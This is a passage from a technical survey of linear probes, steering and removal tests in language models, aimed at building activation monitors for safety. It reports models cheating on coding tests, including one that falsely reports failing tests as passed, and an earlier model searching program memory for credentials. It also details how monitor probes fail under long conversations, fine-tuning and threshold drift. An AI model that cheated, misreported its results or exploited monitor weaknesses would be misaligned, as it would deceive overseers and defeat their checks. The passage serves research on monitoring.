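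One probe rarely finds every direction that carries a property. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on the remaining activations, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction step. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for four of their six properties, with accuracies in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

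| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much removing that property harms word prediction, but six properties are too few to rule one out.

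The control matters most in the first row. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions does almost as much damage as removing the targeted ones. The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is much stronger, because removing 264 targeted directions lowers accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number at random lowers it by only about 4. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

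These results are for BERT's last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries earlier. The setting also matters, because when they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. A finding that the model doesn't use a property therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

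A removal test assumes that the procedure removes the property and little else. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the experiments with methods designed to remove less. For a property with two values, mean projection removes only the difference between the two groups' averages. The groups then have the same average, so a logistic regression fitted to those data can't tell them apart.

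### Directions that detect and steer but fail at removal

An independent researcher ran all three tests on safety-relevant behaviours in April 2026. The work is informal: it appeared as a forum post, without peer review, and covers only refusal and sycophancy in a few open models. For each behaviour, the researcher found one direction by difference of means and another by logistic regression. Steering changed the behaviour in every case, with larger pushes having larger effects, but removal often failed:

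| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

The write-up reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but it also gives an AUROC of 0.49 for Mistral's difference-of-means direction. That direction apparently failed at detection too, so Gemma's refusal direction and Llama's sycophancy direction are the clearer examples of passing two tests and failing the third.

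The sycophancy result fits the two-number example from the beginning, where logistic regression tilted its direction to cancel out formality and so missed the direction in which lying moved the activations. Formality was equally common among lies and honest answers, so it did not affect the difference of means. Gemma's result is the opposite, and the researcher attributes it to a confound that varies widely within each group and also differs between them.

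Suppose instead that the model uses the first number, while the second records formality. Lies are, on average, 1 higher than honest answers on the first number and 3 higher on the second. The difference of means is then (1, 3), which mostly measures formality. Removing this direction changes an activation's first number from a to 0.9a − 0.3c, where c is its second number. This lowers the first number only from 2 to 1.8 for a lie at (2, 0), and raises it from 2 to 2.4 for an informal lie at (2, −2), so removal can strengthen the behaviour. The two groups' averages on the labelled data still become equal, so someone who checked only the averages would think the removal had worked.

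The researcher's remedy was to remove the direction of greatest variation within the groups before taking the difference of means. For Gemma, removing the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 points. When the plain and corrected directions differed a lot, the proposed protocol used the corrected one and then checked that removing it had a statistically clear effect. Of the 22 settings tested, 17 had a working direction. The protocol found one in all 17 and flagged the other five. However, the researcher chose the cut-off between "similar" and "different" directions using these same data.

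Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions makes a related correction in one formula:

w is proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how the activations spread within each group, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ weakens the correction. In the original two-number example, a very large λ gives the difference-of-means direction, (1, 0), and a λ close to zero gives the logistic regression direction, (1, −1). Setting λ to the average variance per dimension, 5, gives (2, −1). A strong correction improves detection because it cancels the noise that formality adds to the score. Steering has no such noise to cancel, which helps to explain why the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means.

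The best direction for steering was not stable, though. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing matched those used for steering. No single method has yet produced the best direction for every use, so a direction meant for detection, steering and removal has to pass a separate test for each.

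### The features behind a truth probe

A direction may pass the removal test because of only a few of the features it reads. Tiwari and colleagues decomposed a truth probe to find which features were responsible. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to label each one "True" or "False" incorrectly, and read the activation just before the answer. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

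They then expressed the activation as a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions and ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking used |w·d|, the absolute dot product of the probe's weights and the feature's direction. The sensitivity ranking used a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature's strength changes the gap between the logits for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, a small overlap, although chance would give fewer than one.

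Finally, they removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown.

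But removing the whole probe direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model does use something along that direction. The probe ranking was a poor guide because it didn't account for how strongly each feature is active. A feature with an overlap of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an overlap of 0.2 and a strength of 5 adds 1. When Tiwari and colleagues took strength into account when choosing features, removing 16 of them flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

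The advantage of the shared features also shrank on new data. With features chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. Shared features were selected partly for their influence on the output, so their larger effect is unsurprising. Selecting for influence alone doesn't explain the effect, however, since the 16 features with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4%.

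Removing the features also did not make the model more honest. Its answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features push the model towards answering "True", whatever the right answer is, so removing them to turn off deception would only have made it answer "False" more often.

These results come from one layer of one model on a True/False task, and the autoencoder reproduced the activations imperfectly. The method failed on a second probe, which detects code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing the top features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations. Researchers need to check that the features contain the probe's signal before interpreting such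 an experiment.

### Reading and steering at different layers

Researchers usually choose the layer where a probe detects best, but this may be the wrong place to intervene. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose the two places separately for three properties in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Property | Best layer for detection | Best five layers for steering |
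|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situation | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For the last two properties, the best detection layer came nine or ten layers after the steering block. One likely reason is that steering at an early layer can affect most of the network's computation, while a late activation reflects what the earlier layers have computed. *Encoded Early, Used Late* found the reverse order for a user's expertise, which was easiest to read before the layers where altering it had an effect. The order evidently varies, so we can infer little from a probe's best layer about where the model uses the information.

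Bajwa and Poesio also measured the effect of steering in two ways. In one, the model judged whether a dialogue showed the property, and they measured how far steering moved this judgement on a scale from its usual value on negative cases (0) to its usual value on positive ones (1). In the other, the model wrote a reply under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly the reply showed the property, from 1 to 10.

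The model's judgements of text often disagreed with the ratings of its own replies. On real conversations, a strong push along the difference of means moved the high-stakes judgement by 1.34, more than the whole gap, but the rating of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy on maths questions, a weaker push moved the judgement in the wrong direction, by −0.92, while the rating of the replies rose from about 1 to 9.42. Coherence also collapsed, so that rise may not show ordinary sycophancy. A study that measures only how a model classifies text can therefore miss an effect on the model's behaviour or suggest one that doesn't exist.

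They chose the steering layers by the judgement measure, and those layers may be poorly suited to changing replies. They used only 24 replies for each setting, and no human checked the ratings. Every steered case started without the property, so the experiment tests whether steering can induce it but not whether steering can remove it.

### Causal variables on unfamiliar inputs

If causal readouts hold up better when circumstances change, they should predict behaviour better on unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on five tasks. Earlier work had found at least part of how models solve each task.

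In one task, the model outputs whether an item's price lies between two bounds. An algorithm for this checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and outputs yes if both hold. To find where the model stores the result of one of these checks, Huang and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and copied part of the activation from one run into the other. They searched for the part whose transfer changed the model's answers to those the algorithm would output if the result of that check were copied in the same way.

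They used a method they call counterfactual simulation to forecast whether the model would answer a new prompt correctly. They copied this part of the model's activation on the new prompt into several runs where it had answered correctly. If those answers again changed as the algorithm predicts, the model had probably computed the intermediate result correctly on the new prompt.

They then altered details that should not matter, for instance by changing the currency sign, translating names or rephrasing the prompt. With a new currency sign, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.86, while a probe on the prompt's last token and the model's confidence in its answer each had 0.63. Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings and beat the earlier methods by 13.84% on average.

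Part of this gain could come from the method, since counterfactual simulation uses many extra runs of the model. The paper also makes a fairer comparison, training the same kind of linear probe on different parts of the activations. On ordinary inputs, the probe on the causal variable and the probe on the last token had the same AUROC in four of the five tasks. On the altered inputs, the causal-variable probe averaged 0.78 and the last-token probe 0.71. That difference came entirely from three tasks, and the probes did about equally well on the other two, general-knowledge questions and questions about Harry Potter. Testing only on ordinary inputs would therefore have given almost no reason to prefer the causal-variable probe.

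Some activations had a strong causal effect on the answer but still predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the results these activations represent easily, whether or not its final answer is right. Showing that the model uses an activation therefore doesn't show how well that activation predicts behaviour, which has to be measured separately. Their method also needs a known algorithm to look for, and there is no agreed algorithm for deception or cheating.

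### A state that precedes reward hacking

*Breaking Bad* tests the hypothesis that reward hacking occurs because models, much like people, cheat when a task is going badly. The test uses no examples of reward hacking. The researchers had three models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or restoring a chair, that went well or badly. The difference in average activations between the two sets of stories gave a direction they call task badness. As a check, they told each model that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time. The score along this direction rose with N up to about ten failures, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds the test had taken, which was in the same message.

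They then measured the score while Qwen3.6-27B worked on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, the score rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length, compared with a rise of only 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. The size of the rise separated cheating runs from the others with an AUROC of 0.77. After the model cheated, the score fell to 0.8%.

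Steering supports the idea that this state contributes to cheating. On a task where the model cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting the task-badness direction at a quarter of the activation's length reduced cheating to 39%. On a task where it cheated in 41% of runs, adding the same amount raised cheating to 87%. A random direction had no effect, but subtracting an unrelated emotion, nostalgia, also lowered cheating from 97% to 83%, so some of the drop isn't specific to task badness. Subtracting desperation, which earlier work had linked to hacking, lowered cheating to 64%.

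With twice the push, cheating stopped completely, but only because the model no longer detected that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a failure message. Judged by the cheating rate alone, this setting would have looked like the best one. The researchers treat the model as working normally for pushes of up to a quarter of the activation's length.

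Even those pushes were about ten times the natural rise before a hack, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating. The result also varies by model. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it had no clear effect, and the score was as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated. In Gemma 4 31B, steering changed cheating in both directions on the contradictory tests but had no effect on a business task with ambiguous rules.

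Task badness shows that a readout can track a cause of a behaviour and still be far from determining it. In Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which cheating runs hacked, so a monitor that raised an alarm at this level would flag most honest runs. The rise within a run is more informative, but an AUROC of 0.77 still leaves many errors.

### Compensation after a removal

Removing a direction can leave the behaviour unchanged even when the model uses that direction, because another feature can produce the same behaviour. In the two-feature example, harm occurs if h1 or h2 is on. If both are on, harm still occurs after h1 is removed, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use h1. Removing both would stop the harm and reveal the mistake.

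Trained models do compensate in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied how language models recall facts and found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation for individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in several models and across ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between cases, so researchers can't apply a simple correction factor to a removal result.

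As a precaution, researchers can rerun the probe at later layers after the removal. If the score has returned, the test hasn't removed the information. Compensation can also be a problem for a monitor that probes only the main component. A backup that can produce the behaviour when researchers remove that component might also produce it on unusual inputs where the component stays inactive, and the probe would not detect it.

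Removing a direction can also change the activations too much. The projection formula sets the score to zero, a value the model may never produce. If honest answers score 8 along some direction and lies score 10, setting the score to zero moves every activation by at least four times the gap between them. Setting it to the average, 9, moves each by half the gap. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) compares these two choices and treats every ablation as a shift whose size depends on the replacement value. On this view, some apparent self-repair may be the model's response to an oversized shift.

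Removing more features does not always have a larger effect either. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% at 126. The last features removed had pushed the answer the other way, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier effect. Testing only one removal size could therefore have given a misleading impression of how much these features matter.

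### Several explanations that pass the same tests

A direction that passes all three tests may not be the only one that would. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically different vectors steered models in the same way, and that varying the prompts did not distinguish them. We should expect this if later layers ignore some directions, because adding an ignored direction to a steering vector changes the vector but not the output. Successful steering therefore does not show that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

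The same is true of complete explanations of how a network computes something. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second.

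The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search through the possible explanations. They found 85 parts of the network that each computed the function perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. A match counted only if it passed interventions like those of Huang and colleagues, meaning that changing the neurons changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

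The median number of explanations that matched perfectly rose from 8 to 3,700 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks, so it's unclear whether they would have more or fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks may not be representative, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

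Probes have a milder version of the problem. Tiwari and colleagues also trained a logistic-regression probe with different penalties on large weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features it weighted most changed almost entirely between no penalty and the strongest penalty. They left this probe out of their main analysis because there was no definite set of "features it relies on".

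Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a system may not need a unique explanation. All the perfect explanations of their small network give the same output for every combination of inputs, so a claim about its output on those inputs holds whichever explanation is right. But the explanations place the intermediate results in different neurons, so monitors based on them would read different neurons. Further training could change some of those neurons and not others, and we can't tell from tests on the original network which monitor would still work.

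## Check that the readout keeps its meaning when context or weights change

Researchers usually test a probe on one version of a model and on fairly short prompts. Users then carry on long conversations with the model, and its developer trains it further. Either can change what a given score means, as we can see by writing the score out in full:

score = w·h(x, c, θ) + b.

Here x is the text that the probe scores, c is the conversation before it, and θ is the model's weights. The probe's w and b stay fixed, but the activation h depends on x, c and θ. The same answer can therefore get a different score when either the conversation or the weights alone change. A developer knows when the weights change and can retest the probe then, but the context changes with every message.

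Long contexts also cause errors by diluting averaged scores, as with Gemini's long prompts, but the problem here is in the individual activations.

### A direction for factual answers

Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tracked one activation direction through whole conversations in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They started with yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" "Yes" and "no" were correct equally often. They gave Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They then trained a logistic regression probe on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was true, and tested it on the rest. Because they supplied both answers, the probe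 also scores answers that Gemma would not give.

They summarise the result in a margin score:

margin = sum over questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer].

If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it adds −2, and no threshold can then accept the true answer and reject the false one. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin.

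In a preliminary test, they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. They then added two examples, including one in which the model claims that the Earth is larger than the sun. The instruction alone greatly reduced the margin on held-out science questions, and adding the examples made it negative. A direction for ethical answers, fitted in the same way, also flipped. Gemma's own answers flipped too, and its accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

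The probe may have produced this result because it learned to recognise the answers expected from Gemma instead of true answers. In an ordinary prompt, the two are nearly always the same. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the direction with opposite-day versions of the questions added to the training data, still labelled by truth. A probe that recognised only expected answers would misclassify many of its training examples. The experiments that follow use the refitted direction.

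### Conversations that reverse the score

They next replayed two finished conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's side. In one, from earlier published work, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. After each conversation, they scored answers to generic questions and to questions about the conversation's topic.

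The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The margin for questions on the topic became negative in both conversations, so the false answers now scored higher than the true ones. The refit had not prevented this, and the original direction gave similar results. Gemma's own answers followed the same pattern, as its accuracy shows:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
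|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

If an operator checked the probe during a conversation by inserting a few science questions, the probe would work well on them. It fails only on the subject of the conversation, where the operator most needs it.

The consciousness labels are open to dispute because they classify a model's claims of subjective experience as false. The chakras conversation matters more because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

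Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages nearly the same, because replaying someone else's conversation could have caused the effect. The margin changed similarly. The reversal appears at about the layer where factuality first becomes easy to decode and persists through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B model and nearly absent in the 4B model, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of its context. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so they could not test for the reversal on those questions.

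Fiction had much less effect. When Gemma's context included a story about a civilisation living inside the sun, the scores for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed the scores more, but still much less than the conversations did.

### Belief, role or the wrong direction

One reading of these results is that the conversation changed the model's belief about chakras and the probe correctly measured that change. This fits with Gemma's answers changing along with the scores, and with unrelated facts being unaffected.

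But the changes reverse too easily to reflect a lasting change of belief. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. They also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin moved a long way back towards the true answers but did not fully recover. They think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and they prefer this explanation to one based on belief.

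Alternatively, the direction may never have represented truth. The refit ruled out that it represents the answer the model is about to give, but only as far as a single opposite-day prompt could distinguish that answer from the truth. The direction could instead represent what the current speaker would believe. On opposite day, the speaker still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth and is only playing a game, so this direction would fit all the training data. It would also change with the side being argued, flip in the chakras conversation, and stay the same when the model writes a story as an author. This reading seems more likely, although the experiments do not establish it.

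The reversal of one direction doesn't show that the activations lack information about what is true, just as the failure of probes to transfer between kinds of deception didn't show that the information was missing there. A better test would train a probe on both sides of many arguments, with labels for what is actually true, and try it on arguments about new topics. If some direction kept its sign there, the activations would have contained the truth and the earlier probes would have measured something else. If none did, truth might still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

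Someone who relies on the probe has the same problem on either reading. A true answer at the start of a conversation and a false one at the end can both fall on the "factual" side of the threshold, and they are then a counterexample pair for the thresholded readout. Finding a direction without labels does not avoid the problem. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions. The directions it found often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on generic questions.

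### Steering that changes sign

The effect of an intervention can also depend on context. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction at the last token before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". Without a conversation, steering along this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakras questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "No". On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation. A steering test that succeeds in one long conversation therefore does not guarantee the same result in another. These experiments do not test whether the factuality direction itself affects behaviour, because the probe reads that direction after the model has chosen its answer.

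A feature's effect can also reverse depending on how strongly it is amplified. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, Anthropic describes a coding session in which an earlier version of the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials. Amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced the searching because the model more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misconduct more common, while stronger amplification led mostly to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its wrongness. A higher score on the feature can therefore make the act more likely in one case and less likely in another, even with the weights unchanged.

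### A rotation that leaves behaviour unchanged

When the weights change, a probe can fail even if the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, suppose a model's last activation has two numbers and its vocabulary has two tokens. The output layer uses the first number as the first token's logit and the second number as the second token's logit. For the activation (2, 0), the logits are 2 and 0, so the model produces the first token with probability 0.88. The probe w = (1, 0) scores this activation as 2.

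Now rotate every activation by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and rotate the output layer to match. The first token's weights change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the second token's from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The activation (2, 0) becomes (0, 2), and its logits are still 2 and 0. All other activations keep their logits too, but their scores on the frozen probe change:

| Activation before | Activation after | Logits before and after | Probe score before | Frozen probe's score after |
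|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, −2) | (2, 0) | 0 and −2 | 0 | 2 |

With an alarm threshold of 1, the probe now misses the first case and raises a false alarm on the second. Both cases give the first token the same probability, so the probe here measures a difference that does not affect the next token. Rotating the probe with the activations, to w′ = (0, 1), restores both scores.

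A training objective that depends only on the model's outputs assigns the same loss to the original and rotated versions of the model, so it does not keep the activations aligned with an old probe. Further training is unlikely to perform an exact rotation, but the objective does not prevent the activations from drifting out of alignment.

### When two models have the same outputs

Lee and Kondor prove that changes of this general kind are the only ones possible at the last layer when the outputs stay the same. Let h and h′ be the last-layer activations of two models on the same input, each with d numbers, and let U and U′ be their output matrices. The theorem has three assumptions:

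- Both models give the same logits on every input in the domain, so U′h′ = Uh.
- The first model's activations on these inputs span all d dimensions.
- Both output matrices have rank d, so any change to an activation alters at least one logit.

There is then exactly one invertible matrix M such that h′ = Mh on every input in the domain, and U′ = UM⁻¹.

Since U′ has rank d, there is a matrix L for which LU′ is the identity. Multiplying both sides of U′h′ = Uh by L gives h′ = LUh, so M = LU. Substituting Mh for h′ gives U′Mh = Uh, and because the activations span the space, U′M = U. If M sent any nonzero vector to zero, U would too, and its rank would be below d, so M must be invertible.

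If the output layer also adds a constant to each logit, the relation becomes h′ = Mh + m, an invertible affine map. Lee and Kondor extend the result to models with equal probabilities but not necessarily equal logits, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. They also prove that models with similar outputs have approximately related activations, with an error that depends on how close the output matrix is to losing rank.

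Every linear probe on the first model therefore has an equivalent on the second. Without constants, the equivalent probe's weights are w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which gives w′·h′ = w·h. But this does not make a frozen probe reliable, because the developer is still running w instead of w′. To find w′, the developer needs M, which means comparing both models' activations on the same inputs. Fine-tuning is also meant to change the outputs, so the assumption of equal outputs rarely holds exactly. Even when it holds over one domain, the models can differ outside it, for example on a prompt that contains a hidden trigger.

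The theorem does not cover earlier layers either, although most of the probes described so far read them. The proof requires the output to be a linear function of the activation, but the layers between a middle layer and the output are nonlinear. Suppose one model represents a quantity a in its middle layer, while another represents a³ and undoes the cube in its later layers. Their outputs can be identical, but no affine map converts a to a³, since none takes 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 1 and 8. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the relation between middle layers need not be affine.

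### Moving probes from Qwen to Mistral

An approximate map may still be good enough in practice. Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5 7B, then moved them to other models without using labels from those models. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen and each target model, and fitted a map between the two models' activations, restricted to the directions the probes can detect. The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes, along with a control in which the target model had random weights.

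| Property | Qwen 7B (original) | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Mistral comes from a different company and gives different outputs, so the theorem does not predict this success. Four of the five probes lost less than 0.1, but the jailbreaking probe lost most of its ability to separate the cases. A developer could not have predicted this from its performance on Qwen. Lee and Kondor describe the result as partial portability and do not claim that a transferred monitor can be used without further tests.

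They also used the transferred probes to pick the best of eight sampled replies. With this selection, Mistral complied with 58.4% of harmful requests, down from 73.8%, and refused 5% of harmless ones. However, the five properties in the table are all properties of a text, and two models trained on large amounts of similar text may well represent them similarly. Whether a model is lying or about to cheat depends on the model itself, so these results provide little evidence about whether a probe for lying or cheating would transfer.

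### Frozen probes after ordinary updates

The more common case is a new version of the same model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze linear probes for four properties in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them after 12 kinds of update. Some updates used quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The others used fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. Each of the 2,520 comparisons tested one probe at one layer before and after one update.

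| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The difference makes sense, because quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes and fine-tuning is meant to change it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning for refusals. The results also depend on which property is probed. Across all updates, 57% of the comparisons for the privacy probes showed a fall of 0.05 or more, compared with only 8% for the refusal probes, even though some of the fine-tuning was designed to change refusals.

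New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information survived the updates. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels or new probes. He ran unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, including the privacy probes, whose AUROC returned to about 0.86, compared with 0.855 originally. Such a map can therefore work at middle layers, where Lee and Kondor's theorem gives no guarantee.

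Drift can be much faster while a model is still in training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model during training fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps, and that an affine map restored them. It also describes a failure in which even newly trained probes lose accuracy, because the model no longer holds the information. Comparing the old probe with a fresh one distinguishes this failure from drift, since a fresh probe restores accuracy only if the model still holds the information.

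### A threshold can fail while AUROC holds

All of these repairs are meant to improve AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. If an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same, but the number of alarms can change a lot. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold flags the top 1%. If every score then shifts upwards by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

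Shifts of this size happen in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then measured the false-positive rate after updates to public models. In the worst of 18 cases, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in ten of the cases and at least halved in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. All 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC.

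In a million interactions, the worst case would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. An operator would probably notice that. A threshold that has become too high is harder to notice because the only sign is fewer alarms, which could also mean that users are behaving better.

To restore the false-positive rate, the developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. In the nine cases of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. Mapping the activations back to the old model did not restore the rate. With one common kind of map, the rate at the old threshold was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 settings they tried, so a realigned probe evidently needs a new threshold as well. Duan had concluded that no repaired probe needed its scores recalibrated, but based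 that conclusion on AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Harmless prompts give no information about the miss rate, which takes labelled bad cases to measure.

The same kind of shift can occur within a conversation. In the consciousness conversation, Lampinen and colleagues found that true and false answers swapped places and that both also moved somewhat towards the "non-factual" side. The margin does not reflect this shared shift, but the shift would affect results based on a fixed threshold.

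### Drift during post-training

Post-training turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Anthropic took transcripts that ended just before a misaligned action and had both the pretrained and final versions of Claude Mythos Preview continue them. Cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions became more common over post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common.

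Anthropic tried to trace these changes to particular features and mostly failed. It reports that the causal effects of individual features "often changed over the course of post-training", and it found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in how active it was. If a feature for cheating becomes less active during post-training, the model may therefore still cheat more, because the same activity now has a different effect. Anthropic does not say how many features changed, so the finding shows only that such changes were common enough to obstruct its analysis. The evidence is still unusually relevant because it comes from a frontier model that Anthropic was preparing for release.

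The results of steering and removal tests therefore apply only to the checkpoint researchers tested. For another checkpoint, training a new probe with a high AUROC is not a substitute for rerunning those tests.

Training a model against a readout can also break the readout's link with behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of handling the probe during such training: freezing it, updating it from its current weights after every training step, and retraining it from scratch each time. It tests them with probes for harmful replies in Mistral 7B and in a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused requests.

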